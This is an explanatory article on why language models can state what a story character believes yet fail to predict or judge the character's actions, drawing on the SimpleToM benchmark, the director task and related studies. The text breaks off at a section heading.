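# Why language models can state what a person believes yet fail to use it to predict or judge what the person does

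## What is the difference between stating a belief and using it?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to reason from them. Psychologists have tested it in children for more than forty years, and more recently researchers have given similar tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these models do well when asked what a character in a story knows, but much worse when asked to predict what the character will do next or to judge whether the character acted sensibly.

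*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a two-sentence story. A tube of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it. Mary picks up the tube in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The tester asks a model whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould (no), whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould (pay), and, after adding that she paid, whether that was reasonable (yes). A model that can state what Mary believes but can't use it answers the first question correctly, then predicts that she will report mould she doesn't know about, or judges that she was wrong to pay.

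"Is Mary aware of the mould?" is an attribution question, because it is directly about a mental state. The other two are applied questions, because their answers depend on what Mary knows but neither is directly about her knowledge. The question about her next step is a behaviour question, and the one about whether she acted reasonably is a judgment question. The mould is the key information, which the reader has and Mary lacks. Paying is the unaware action, which she would take without the key information, and reporting the mould is the aware action, which she would take with it.

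### From what Mary can see to how we should judge her

The three answers follow from one chain of inference. Mary cannot see the crisps, because the tube is opaque and shoppers do not open packets before they pay. Since she cannot see the mould and nobody has told her about it, she does not know it is there. A shopper who knows of no fault and is already walking to the till presumably means to buy, so she will pay. Paying is reasonable because she has every reason to think the food is good, even if it turns out to be bad.

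Almost none of this is written in the story. Gu and colleagues deliberately left words such as "see", "notice" and "believe" out of their stories, so that readers have to know already that a Pringles tube is opaque.

Each link also needs something the previous one does not supply. Predicting what Mary will do takes a guess at what she wants, as well as the knowledge that she is unaware of the mould. Judging her also takes a standard, namely that conduct should be judged by what the person knew rather than by how things were. Gu and colleagues describe the judgment question as requiring the longest chain of reasoning, since a reader must first work out what Mary knows and then what she would do. That seems slightly too strict, because the question states what Mary did, so a reader can go straight from her ignorance to the verdict. Her ignorance is essential either way, because paying for the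 crisps would be strange if she knew about the mould.

Two imagined cases in the same paper illustrate what could go wrong outside a test. In one, an AI assistant has read complaints that a growth hormone got into the meat at a burger restaurant where Matt, a professional athlete, often has dinner. If the assistant assumes Matt also knows this, it will predict that he will refuse the burger, so it won't warn him. In the other, Alice packs her husband a lunch with carrots that she doesn't know carry E. coli, and he dies. An AI judge that overlooked her ignorance would find her guilty, although common-law courts usually require a guilty mind as well as a guilty act.

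### Why the tests use false beliefs

The standard test of theory of mind goes back to Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983). A child hears that Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and that his mother moves it somewhere else while he is away. The child is then asked where Maxi will look for it. In the better-known Sally-Anne task, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used in 1985, Sally leaves a marble in her basket and Anne moves it to a box. Younger children tend to point to where the object is now, but from about the age of four, most point to where Maxi or Sally left it. In a third variant, the Smarties task of 1987, a sweet tube contains something other than sweets. The example of Mary's Pringles is clearly related to this task.

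All of these stories involve a false belief, which here includes being unaware of a fact that matters, as Mary is. If Mary had opened the tube and seen the mould, a reader who thought about her state of mind would correctly predict that she would report it. A reader who ignored Mary and only asked what one ought to do with mouldy crisps would make the same prediction, so the tester could not tell which way the reader had reasoned. The two ways of reasoning lead to different answers only when the character's view differs from the facts, which is the reason Gu and colleagues give for using only false-belief stories.

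The classic test question, "Where will Sally look?", is already a behaviour question by the definition above. But the belief and the action in that story have the same content, because Sally thinks the marble is in the basket and she looks in the basket. Anyone who has worked out the belief needs almost no further reasoning to predict the action. Mary's case has no such overlap, since "she is unaware of the mould" includes nothing about paying. This may be why the gap between stating and using a belief attracted little notice while most tests of language models were variations on Sally and Anne.

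A false belief is necessary for a good test but does not make one by itself. François Quesque and Yves Rossetti reviewed the classic tasks in 2020 and set two conditions, which Gu and colleagues adopt for their own work:

- Success must show that the respondent can tell another's mental state from their own.
- The tester must be able to rule out simpler processes, such as learned associations, as the explanation of success.

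Mary's story meets the first condition because the model has the key information, Mary does not, and the right answers depend on what she knows. This assumes that what a model has read in the prompt counts as its own knowledge. The second condition is much harder to meet with language models. A model may have seen many retellings of the Sally-Anne story during training, and if a story says outright that somebody "does not notice" something, the model can get the answer from those words alone. Leaving such words out prevents this, but if the character never knows the key information in any of the stories in a set, "not aware" is always correct, and a respondent could learn to give that answer every time.

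### Where the explicit/applied distinction comes from

The papers on language models use "explicit theory of mind" for success on attribution questions and "applied theory of mind" for success on applied questions. Both terms come from clinical psychology, where the distinction describes children who pass theory of mind tests in the laboratory but struggle outside it.

In *Explicit vs. applied theory of mind competence* (2016), Tiffany Hutchins and colleagues compared age-matched groups of boys and young men who were typically developing, were autistic, or had attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They measured explicit competence with laboratory-type tasks and applied competence with an instrument closer to everyday life. The typically developing group scored near the top on both measures, and the autistic group scored near the bottom on both. The ADHD group scored high on the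 explicit tasks, with no difference from the typically developing group at any level of difficulty, but low on the applied measure. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that children with ADHD can solve the traditional tasks but do not apply that competence in everyday life. They attributed the autistic group's difficulties to a deeper problem with representing mental states at all.

So a low applied score can have two different causes. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the results of explicit and applied theory of mind collectively*, found the same ambiguity among autistic children. They define explicit theory of mind as conceptual knowledge about others' mental states and applied theory of mind as the ability to use such skills in real-life contexts. Children with the same applied score, they report, can have a range of explicit scores, and so may differ widely in what they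 understand. They therefore propose cutoffs for interpreting the two scores together, to identify children with mismatched scores. The mismatch can go either way, and some children may do better in practice than on direct questions.

The analogy with language models has limits. Lee and colleagues use "applied" to mean real life, whereas the applied question in SimpleToM is another written question with two options, about the same two sentences. SimpleToM's comparison is cleaner in one respect, because Gu and colleagues hold the story fixed and change only the question. Hutchins and colleagues used different instruments for the two competences, so part of the difference between scores could come from the instruments. But "applied" also means less in SimpleToM, since a model that passes has shown only that it can use a belief to answer a written question.

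The cognitive psychologist Ian Apperly makes a finer division between inferring another person's mental state, storing it, and using it. In Mary's case, a reader has to infer that she does not know about the mould, remember this, and use it to answer a question about paying. An attribution question tests only the first step. When a correct attribution precedes a wrong prediction, either a later step failed or the respondent did not make the inference until asked.

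### Adults who know what another person sees and do not use it

Healthy adults can also fail to use what they know about another person's beliefs. The best-known evidence is the director task, which Boaz Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr ran in 2003. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) describes and repeats it. Two people sit on opposite sides of a grid of sixteen compartments holding everyday objects. One is the director, a confederate of the experimenters who follows a script to tell the other, the participant, which objects to move. Some compartments are closed on the director's side, so only the participant can see what is in them, and the participant knows this.

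On a critical trial, the director might tell the participant to move the tape. Both can see a cassette tape. Only the participant can see a roll of sticky tape in a closed compartment, so the director cannot mean that one. Participants still tried to move the hidden object in 30% of critical trials, and 71% of them did so at least once in four trials. In a control condition, the experimenters replaced the hidden object with one that did not fit the instruction, such as a battery, and nobody reached for it. Eye-tracking showed that participants also looked at the hidden object more often and for longer when it fitted the instruction.

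Keysar and colleagues took this to mean that people interpret speech from their own point of view by default and adjust for the other person's only with effort. Hawkins and Goodman doubt this, arguing that a speaker who knows the listener can see extra objects will normally say something more precise than "the tape", and that listeners expect this. A listener who hears only "the tape" may therefore pick the object that fits the words best, which in the original materials was often the hidden one. On this account, the error comes from a sensible expectation about the speaker, and forming that expectation itself uses theory of mind.

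To test the idea, they moved the game online and had real participants act as directors, once using the original script and once choosing their own words.

| Experiment | Tried to move the hidden object at least once | At least twice | Share of critical cases | At least once, in the control condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keysar, Lin and Barr, scripted | 71% | 46% | 30% | 0% |
| Hawkins and Goodman, scripted | 93% | 57% | 43% | 7% |
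| Hawkins and Goodman, free wording | 61% | 32% | 24% | 0% |

Free wording helped because directors used more precise labels. Twenty independent raters confirmed that these labels fitted the intended object much better than the hidden one, which was not true of the scripted labels. Much of the remaining error came from two sets of objects that are hard to tell apart in words (two hairbrushes, two erasers). Without them, the share of wrong moves falls from 24% to 10%, which is still well above the control condition. The samples were small, with 17 pairs in the scripted version before exclusions and 32 in the free one. The expectation about speakers seems to explain a good part of the errors, but probably not all.

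Another result is harder to reconcile with the charitable reading. In *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?*, Apperly, Carroll and colleagues had adults follow instructions using either the speaker's perspective or an arbitrary rule. The adults made more errors when using the speaker's perspective, but having to switch between perspectives did not affect their error rate. The difficulty seems to arise when people have to use what the speaker knows to interpret what the speaker says. However, Rubio-Fernández (2017) denies that the director task is a reliable test of theory-of-mind use in communication.

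A respondent can know something about another mind and still answer as if it did not, so a wrong prediction about Mary does not prove that a language model has no grasp of what she knows. But the human errors arise in a live exchange, where people can see a tempting object that fits the instruction. A model that reads two sentences about a tube of crisps is not in that situation, so the same distraction cannot explain its errors.

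### How a language model answers, and what its score means

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. Developers adjust the program's internal numbers until it predicts very large amounts of existing text well, and then train it further to follow instructions. For a multiple-choice test, the model receives the story, the question and the options as text. Testers can let it write a reply and read off the option it names, or they can compute the probability it assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and take the most probable one. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) use the second method in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*.

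A model normally gets the three questions about Mary one at a time. The prompt for the behaviour question doesn't include the model's answer to the attribution question unless the tester copies it in. Nothing in the procedure forces the answers to agree. A person who had just said aloud that Mary does not know would find the behaviour question easier, because they would remember what they had said.

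Chance level is the average accuracy of blind guessing, which is one divided by the number of options. SimpleToM has two options, so its chance level is 50%. Other tests that Saxena and colleagues use have between three and fifteen options, with chance levels from 33% down to about 7%, so a score of 30% can be poor on one test and respectable on another. On a two-option test, a score far below 50% suggests a consistent error rather than guessing. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, got only 7.6% of SimpleToM's behaviour questions right because it picked the aware action almost every time, as a reader would who reasoned from the mould and ignored what Mary knows.

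The measure that recurs in this literature is the explicit-to-applied gap. Saxena and colleagues define it as a subtraction:

gap = accuracy on attribution questions − accuracy on applied questions

A model that gets 95% of the attribution questions and 60% of the applied ones right has a gap of 35 percentage points. A small gap is a good sign only if both accuracies are high, because a model that scores 50% on each by guessing has a gap of zero. Saxena and colleagues therefore report both accuracies alongside the gap.

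## How large is the gap on the main test, SimpleToM?

Most of the evidence for the gap comes from SimpleToM, which asks all three kinds of question about the same stories. Gu and colleagues ran it on 21 models, and ten of them answered more than 95% of the attribution questions correctly. Those ten models answered between 49.5% and 84.1% of the behaviour questions correctly, and between 9.6% and 65.8% of the judgment questions. Several of them therefore did far worse than chance (50%) on the judgment questions.

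### From 3,600 generated stories to 1,147

Gu and colleagues first posted the paper in October 2024 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They started from ten everyday situations in which someone lacks information for an ordinary reason, such as a closed packet or a locked phone.

| Situation | Example of what the character doesn't know | Stories in the final set |
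|---|---|---|
| Food in a grocery shop | The milk went bad in storage | 168 |
| Reused branded containers | A KFC bag has yogurt in it | 164 |
| Containers for personal belongings | A school bag has a new toy in it | 142 |
| Products with pretentious labels | The "organic" fruit is ordinary fruit | 139 |
| Healthcare products | A new drug has unreported side effects | 130 |
| Service businesses behind the scenes | The chef has not cleaned the wok for days | 119 |
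| Second-hand goods | The fridge sometimes makes a loud noise | 99 |
| Unethical acts out of sight | A pupil on another floor cheated in the exam | 87 |
| Locked devices and accounts | What is in someone else's utility account | 62 |
| Body features under clothing | A schoolmate has a scar on the stomach | 37 |

For each situation, the researchers wrote one story by hand. They then had language models suggest suitable people and objects and write three stories about each set, varying how bad the unknown fact is. In the example they gave the models, Mary's bag of crisps contains mouldy crisps in the mild version, a dead cockroach in the middle one and several fried rats in the severe one. The models also wrote the unaware and the aware action for each story. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus produced 1,200 stories in a first round, and the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 2,400 in a second,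 for a total of 360 per situation.

Every story has two sentences, one giving the key information and one describing what the character is doing. The models were told to describe only actions, not thoughts or feelings, and to avoid words such as "secret" and "hidden" that would reveal the character's ignorance. They did not always comply. In one story printed in the paper, Emily has a venomous snake "hidden" in her toolbox and a neighbour "sees" her carrying the toolbox. This is a minor slip, because the neighbour sees only the toolbox and a reader still has to infer that nobody can see through it.

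Human annotators then checked each story. Gu and colleagues set a qualifying test on five stories, which 19 of 100 crowdworkers passed, and gave every generated story to three of the qualified workers with four questions:

- Is the key information something out of the ordinary?
- Is the character unlikely to notice it?
- Would the character take the unaware action only without the key information?
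- Would the character take the aware action only with it?

A story stayed in the set if none of the three workers answered "no" to any of the four questions. The first two questions also allowed a middle answer ("possibly", "somewhat unlikely"), which did not disqualify the story. Just under a third of the stories passed, 1,147 in all. The pass rate was about the same for each of the four models that wrote the stories, but it differed much more between situations. Nearly half of the grocery stories passed, but only about a tenth of those about body features. Each story has three questions, so the final test has 3,441 questions.

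### The scores

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the 21 models.

| Model | Attribution | Behaviour | Judgment | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 | 55.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 | 63.3 |
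| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 79.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 | 79.7 |

GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview are reasoning models, which write a chain of thought (reasoning text) before they answer. The numbers in the Llama names give a model's size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Gu and colleagues give a 95% margin of error of at most 2.9 points either way for a single score. That margin accounts only for chance in which stories are in the set, not for how the scores would change with a differently worded prompt.

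Size seems to help with prediction. Llama-3.1-405B scores about 20 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B on the behaviour questions. On the judgment questions, however, the small model scores 54.6% and the large one only 10.0%. Gu and colleagues suspect that small models with judgment scores near 50% are guessing. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B support this, because its judgments were nearly unrelated to its predictions. It predicted the wrong action but gave the right judgment in 33% of the stories, and did the opposite in 17%. Combined with the totals in the table, these figures imply that it got both right in about 21.5% of stories. If its judgments and predictions were unrelated, the expected share would be 38.5% of 54.6%, or 21.0%.

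Guessing can't explain the large model's 10.0%, since guessing between two options would score about 50%. The model answered that the character's behavior was unreasonable in about nine stories out of ten, even though it had answered in almost all of them that the character was unlikely to know of the problem.

Newer models are not reliably better. The September 2024 version of o1-preview has the best behaviour score of all 21 models. The full o1 model, from December 2024, scored 58.8% on behaviour and 32.5% on judgment, and setting its reasoning effort to high added only about a point to each. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in the paper and also falls well short of o1-preview on both applied questions.

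### What an average conceals

Llama-3.1-8B has a higher average than Llama-3.1-405B (60.4% against 55.4%) only because its judgments are close to random, while the larger model's are consistently wrong. The larger model is much better at saying what characters know and at predicting what they will do.

The trouble is built into the arithmetic. SimpleToM has as many behaviour questions as judgment questions, so accuracy on the applied questions taken together is the mean of the two scores. In terms of the explicit-to-applied gap, the overall average is then:

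average = attribution accuracy − ⅔ × gap

An average of 60% could therefore come from a model that scores 60% on everything and has no gap, or from one that scores 100% on attribution and has a gap of 60 points. The first model is generally weak at reading the stories, while the second reads them well and fails only when it has to use what it has read. These two faults probably need different remedies.

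Saxena and colleagues found an even starker case when they ran Llama-3.1-8B themselves. Its overall score was 51.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing on a two-option test, but it scored 99.4% on attribution, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgment. They recommend reporting behaviour and judgment separately from each other as well, because some attempts to improve one made the other worse.

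### In how many stories does a model contradict itself?

Every story in SimpleToM comes with every question, so we can work out the minimum number of stories in which a model got the belief right and the judgment wrong about the same character. On a test without this design, a gap between the two percentages would not be enough to prove that this ever happened, because the errors could fall in different stories.

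Take GPT-5. It answered 40.0% of the judgment questions correctly, so it misjudged the character in 60.0% of the 1,147 stories, or about 688. It got the attribution question wrong in only 1.5%, or about 17. Suppose that all 17 of those stories were also among the 688, which is the arrangement most favourable to the model. That still leaves about 671 stories, or 58.5%, in which GPT-5 correctly said what the character knew and then misjudged what the character did. The general rule is:

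share of stories with the belief right and the judgment wrong ≥ attribution accuracy − judgment accuracy

The right-hand side is the gap for judgment questions, so the gap is a minimum rate of inconsistency. For GPT-5, the true rate can't be much higher than this minimum, because the model misjudged only 60.0% of the stories. The same subtraction for behaviour shows that GPT-5 got the belief right but predicted the wrong action in at least 34.1% of stories, or about 391. Even DeepSeek-R1, the best of the 21 models at judgment, must have got the belief right and the judgment wrong in at least 31.5% of stories.

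The rule is not very informative for a model that is weak on attribution. GPT-3.5 scored 36.5% on attribution and 29.1% on judgment, so the true figure could be anywhere from 7.4% to 36.5%.

Gu and colleagues also checked how far these differences depend on the particular stories. They recalculated the differences 10,000 times, each time using 1,147 stories drawn at random from the set, with repeats allowed. For GPT-5, the middle 95% of the results ranged from 55.7 to 61.4 points for the difference between attribution and judgment, and from 31.4 to 36.8 points for the difference between attribution and behaviour. Among the models analysed this way, o1-preview had the smallest difference between attribution and behaviour, at 9.5 to 13.4 points, which is still clearly above zero.

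### Where the chain first breaks

Gu and colleagues also take the questions about each story in order (belief attribution, behaviour, judgment) and record the first one each model gets wrong, if any. They find that most models answer all three correctly for very few stories.

The accuracies in the table are enough to fix the rough proportions for Llama-3.1-405B:

| First error | Share of stories |
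|---|---|
| Attribution | 2.2% |
| Behaviour | 39.6% to 41.8% |
| Judgment | 46.0% to 58.2% |
| None (all three right) | 10.0% at most |

So this model rarely gets the belief wrong. In about two stories out of five, it states the belief correctly but predicts the wrong action. In roughly half, it gets both the belief and the action right, but calls the action unreasonable when told that the character took it. The share of stories with all three answers right can be at most 15.3% for GPT-4o, which is its judgment score, and at most 40.0% for GPT-5.

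Counting only the first error in each story makes sense if each answer depends on the one before, as Gu and colleagues assume. If the answers don't depend on each other, the method can miss real successes, because it ignores correct answers that come after an error. Llama-3.1-8B predicted the behaviour wrongly but judged it correctly in 33% of stories, and all of these count as failures at behaviour or earlier. Little is lost in this case, because those correct judgments were probably lucky guesses. But the method doesn't distinguish lucky guesses from correct judgments that a model reached without relying on its prediction.

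### Healthcare products against the rest

The overall scores average over large differences between the ten situations. Models predict behaviour best in the stories about healthcare products, where prediction scores come close to attribution scores across models. In one of these stories, a sports therapist knows that a recovery cream contains a banned substance but promotes it to an athlete to earn a commission. Models tend to predict correctly that the athlete will buy the cream. But when told in the judgment question that the athlete bought it, they tend to call the purchase unreasonable.

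Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain the good predictions, since it makes models more alert where health and drugs are involved. This is possible, but alertness to a dangerous cream could equally lead a model to predict that the athlete avoids it. The way the story is written may be a simpler explanation. In the story, the therapist explicitly "knows" about the substance, has a motive for keeping quiet, and recommends the cream to the athlete. The ban on words about mental states covers only the unaware character, so a story like this can come close to stating who knows what. The recommendation also gives the athlete a reason to buy the cream, whereas nobody in Mary's story recommends the crisps to her.

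GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B all make somewhat better judgments, though still poor ones, in the two situations that involve closed containers. Gu and colleagues point out that these stories resemble the Smarties task, and that similar stories may have been in the models' training data. If so, the higher scores reflect familiarity more than skill, and the lower scores in the other situations are a better measure of the models' ability.

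The strongest models differ in which stories they find hard. o1-preview gets close to a perfect score on all three questions in the stories about healthcare and reused branded containers. Its attribution answers are worse for products with pretentious labels than in the other situations, and somewhat worse than those of the three models just named. GPT-4o most often goes wrong first at the behaviour question when the story is about a container for personal belongings. This is less true of the other leading models.

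This unevenness affects how some of the totals should be read. GPT-4o was probably not guessing at random on the behaviour questions, even though its score of 49.5% is statistically indistinguishable from chance. It got nearly all of the 130 healthcare stories right. If it had got all of them right, its score on the other 1,017 would be about 43%, and those stories also mix easier and harder situations. The totals also depend on how many stories of each kind passed the annotators' check. If the annotators had passed as many stories about body features as about groceries, every model's overall score would be somewhat different.

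Scores for a single situation are also much less certain than the totals. The margin of error around a score of 50% is about 8 points either way for the 168 grocery stories and about 16 for the 37 stories about body features. A ten-point difference between two models on a situation with few stories could easily be chance.

### How people do on the same questions

To see whether people show the same gap, Gu and colleagues took 50 stories, five from each situation, and collected one crowdworker's answer to each of the 150 questions. People were highly accurate on all three kinds of question, and their accuracy dropped much less from attribution to judgment than the models' did.

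The human sample has only 50 answers for each kind of question. If people's true accuracy were 90%, a sample this size could easily give a figure 8 points higher or lower. The sample is large enough to show that people do better than GPT-5, which got 40.0% of judgments right, but too small to show whether people have a small gap too. Each question also got only one answer, so a wrong answer could come from a careless worker or from a question on which sensible people disagree.

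The comparison between people and models is also a little uneven. The human sample gives every situation equal weight, so stories about body features make up a tenth of it, but only about 3% of the full test that the models took. Gu and colleagues do not say whether the same person answered all three questions about a story. Someone who did would have had an advantage over the models, which got each question separately.

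High human scores on attribution and behaviour are not very surprising, because a story entered the set only if three people had accepted its two actions and its claim that the character was unlikely to notice something. But the annotators answered four questions, none of them about whether the unaware action was reasonable. The 50 human judgments are therefore the only direct check in the paper that people agree with the answer key on the judgment question, where models do worst.

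### Scores for models released in 2026

Newer models have since replaced all of those in Gu and colleagues' table. The figures above cover models released up to August 2025, the most recent being GPT-5. A search of research papers in October 2026 found no SimpleToM scores for that year's flagship models.

In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including two lesser models from 2026, on 297 of the SimpleToM stories. They were mainly interested in a new kind of model that returns a choice with probabilities instead of text, but they included seven ordinary language models for comparison. They combine behaviour and judgment into one applied score. The last column of the table gives the gap calculated the same way from Gu and colleagues' results.

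| Model | Attribution | Applied | Gap, in points | Gap in Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna (2026) | 87.2 | 31.0 | 56 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 90.2 | 55.4 | 35 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.2 | 40.9 | 50 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.5 | 56.7 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.6 | 38.0 | 52 | 18 |

GPT-5.6-Luna has the largest gap of all twelve models. This is weak evidence that models have made no progress, because neither of the 2026 models had much chance to reason. Chung and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Luna at low effort, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking mode off and a 32-token answer limit. A flagship model with time to reason could do much better, as o1-preview did in its day, or no better than GPT-5.

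The new scores also can't be compared directly with the old ones. Both teams tested the same version of GPT-3.5, but its attribution score was 36.5% in one paper and 89.6% in the other. The smaller selection of stories is unlikely to explain a 53-point difference, so the wording of the prompts probably matters a good deal. The gap for Llama-3.1-8B varies almost as widely, from 26 points in Chung and colleagues' results to 42 in Gu and colleagues' and 72 in those of Saxena and colleagues, who scored option probabilities rather than written answers.

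A figure such as "a gap of 42 points" therefore applies only to one way of running the test. The direction of the gap is much more stable than its size. In all three papers, every model that got more than 80% of the attribution questions right did worse on the applied questions, by at least 21 points when behaviour and judgment are taken together. Saxena and colleagues, who tested models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, leave open whether this holds for frontier models.

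## Could the gap be an artefact of the test?

The character lacks the key information in every SimpleToM story, so the right answers are always the same: "not aware", the unaware action and "reasonable". A model that always gave these answers would get a perfect score without understanding any of the stories. Critics can also object that the attribution question contains a hint, that the judgment question is badly worded, that the scores depend on how testers extract the answers, or that some stories are faulty. Not all of these faults would produce a gap, and some would make it look smaller than it is.

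### What fixed habits would score

The table gives the expected scores, in per cent, of three hypothetical respondents who never think about the character. The first always assumes that the character is ignorant of the problem. The second always assumes that the character knows whatever the reader knows, so it expects Mary to report the mould and finds it unreasonable that she paid. The third guesses. The last two columns give their expected scores if every story also had a true-belief twin, such as one in which Mary opens the tube and sees the mould.

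| Habit | Attribution | Behaviour | Judgment | All questions, with twins | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume ignorance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Assume the reader's knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Guess | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Each habit earns the same score on all three questions, so none of them produces a gap. For example, a model that had learned to always assume ignorance would do well on the applied questions too. A gap appears only if the model switches habits, assuming the person is ignorant when asked about awareness but assuming they know what the reader knows when asked about anything else. That model would score 100% on the awareness question and 0% on the other two.

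When a score is far below 50%, we can also work out roughly how often the model wasn't guessing. About half of all guesses on a two-option question are right, so wrong guesses are about as common as lucky ones. The lucky ones can't outnumber the correct answers. Any wrong answers beyond that number must have another cause:

share of stories with a systematic error ≥ 1 − 2 × accuracy

Llama-3.1-405B got 10.0% of the judgment questions right, so it made a systematic error in at least 80% of stories. The minimum is about 69% for GPT-4o but only 20% for GPT-5, which got 40.0% right, so guessing could account for much more of GPT-5's poor score. The formula gives no information for accuracies above 50%, such as GPT-5's on behaviour.

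High scores are much less informative, because a model that always answers "not aware" gets 100% on attribution. Saxena and colleagues report that GPT-oss-20B, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model that anyone can download, scored 100.0% on attribution, 69.6% on behaviour and 3.1% on judgment. The right answer to the attribution question is "No" and the wrong answer to the judgment question is "Not reasonable", so a model that always chose the negative answer would score 100% on attribution and 0% on judgment.

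The constant key also makes some improvements hard to interpret. When Saxena and colleagues showed GPT-oss-20B one answered question from an unrelated situation before each test question, its judgment score rose from 3.1% to 42.2%. The example may have led the model to consider what people know, or it may only have shown the model that assuming ignorance gives the correct answer. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment does not isolate the effect of a preference for particular answers.

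### Should SimpleToM have included true beliefs?

Gu and colleagues left out true-belief stories because a respondent can answer them from the facts alone. That is a good reason not to use only true-belief stories, but a weak reason not to add them to a false-belief test. When a test includes both kinds, a respondent that always assumes the belief is true, or always assumes it is false, never gets both twins right, as the last column of the table shows.

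Adding the twins would probably not have taken much work. Every story already has an aware action, and the annotators checked that the character would take it only if they had the key information. Most stories would need little more than a sentence in which the character finds out. The correct answer to the judgment question would then reverse, since it is not reasonable for Mary to pay for crisps she knows are mouldy.

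The omission can't have caused the low applied scores, but it makes the belief scores harder to interpret. When a model says that 98% of the characters are unaware, we can't tell whether it would have said "aware" about a character who had seen the problem.

### A hint that only the attribution question contains

The attribution question is whether Mary is "likely to be aware that" the tube has mouldy crisps in it. This wording repeats the key information and raises the possibility that she doesn't have it, while "What will Mary likely do next?" does neither. The attribution question also uses "aware", the kind of trigger word that the stories avoid.

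There is good evidence that such words can affect answers regardless of what a character has seen. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 models on 192 short Sally-Anne stories from a set that Sean Trott and colleagues published in 2023. In half of the stories the main character is away when someone moves an object, and in the other half the character watches. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence, either "X thinks the book is in the …" or "X goes to get the book from the …", and the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two locations. The first ending works like an attribution question and the second like a behaviour question. The stories also vary which location they mention first and which last, so a model can't succeed by repeating the last one mentioned.

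The table below shows the percentage of correct answers from four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training, before the models had learned to follow instructions. OLMo 2's training data is public, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched it to make sure that it did not contain the stories. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Ending and story | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
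| "thinks", false belief | 29.2 | 56.2 | 93.8 | 97.9 |
| "goes to get", false belief | 25.0 | 4.2 | 54.2 | 83.3 |
| "thinks", true belief | 75.0 | 68.8 | 18.8 | 35.4 |
| "goes to get", true belief | 77.1 | 100.0 | 89.6 | 75.0 |
| Gap on false-belief stories alone | 4.2 | 52.0 | 39.6 | 14.6 |
| Gap on all stories | 1.0 | 10.4 | −15.6 | −12.5 |

Much of the 13B model's apparent skill at stating false beliefs seems to be a tendency to name the old location after the word "thinks". When the character has watched the move, the model gets fewer than one in five "thinks" sentences right. On the false-belief stories alone, it appears good at stating beliefs and poor at predicting actions, with a gap of about 40 points. Over all the stories, however, it is better at the action sentences by about 16 points.

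The same pattern appears across the 17 models. The word "thinks" helps with false beliefs and hurts with true ones, and larger models do better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. Training models to follow instructions weakens the pattern somewhat, while further training for reasoning strengthens it. Adults also find the true-belief stories slightly harder, but the difference is far smaller than in the models.

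Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from ordinary usage. A speaker who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say that Alex "knows" it. "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that the speaker doubts it or knows that Bo didn't go. A model trained on many such uses of "thinks" may come to associate the word with false beliefs.

To test whether the word drives the answers, they gave the instruction-tuned 7B model pairs of prompts that differed only in the ending, recorded its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), and subtracted one set from the other. They call the resulting direction in the model's internal space a "think" vector. They built each vector from eleven of the twelve basic scenarios and tried it on the twelfth, so that it couldn't contain information about the story being tested.

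Adding the vector while the model processed a "goes to get" sentence made it more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effect, with both "goes to get" and "thinks" sentences. So the same vector can push the model towards a false-belief answer whether or not the character has a false belief. The vector may not represent the word "thinks" alone, since the two endings also differ in other ways. The study covers only these two verbs.

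These findings don't transfer directly to SimpleToM. Predicting that Mary will pay takes more reasoning than predicting where Sally will look. "Aware" also differs from "thinks": asking whether Mary is aware of the mould assumes there is mould, so the explanation about doubtful speakers doesn't apply. But people may mostly ask whether someone is aware of a problem when they suspect that the person isn't, and a model could have learned that association instead.

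If the missing hint caused the whole gap, adding it to the applied questions should close the gap. Gu and colleagues added an instruction to "think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of" to the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the question). Behaviour scores for GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose by 19 to 25 points, to between 68.6% and 88.9%. Judgment scores rose by only about 5 points for GPT-4o and Llama, to 20.5% and 15.4%, and to 52.2% for Claude. The missing hint may therefore explain a good part of the behaviour gap, but much less of the judgment gap.

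### Rewording the judgment question

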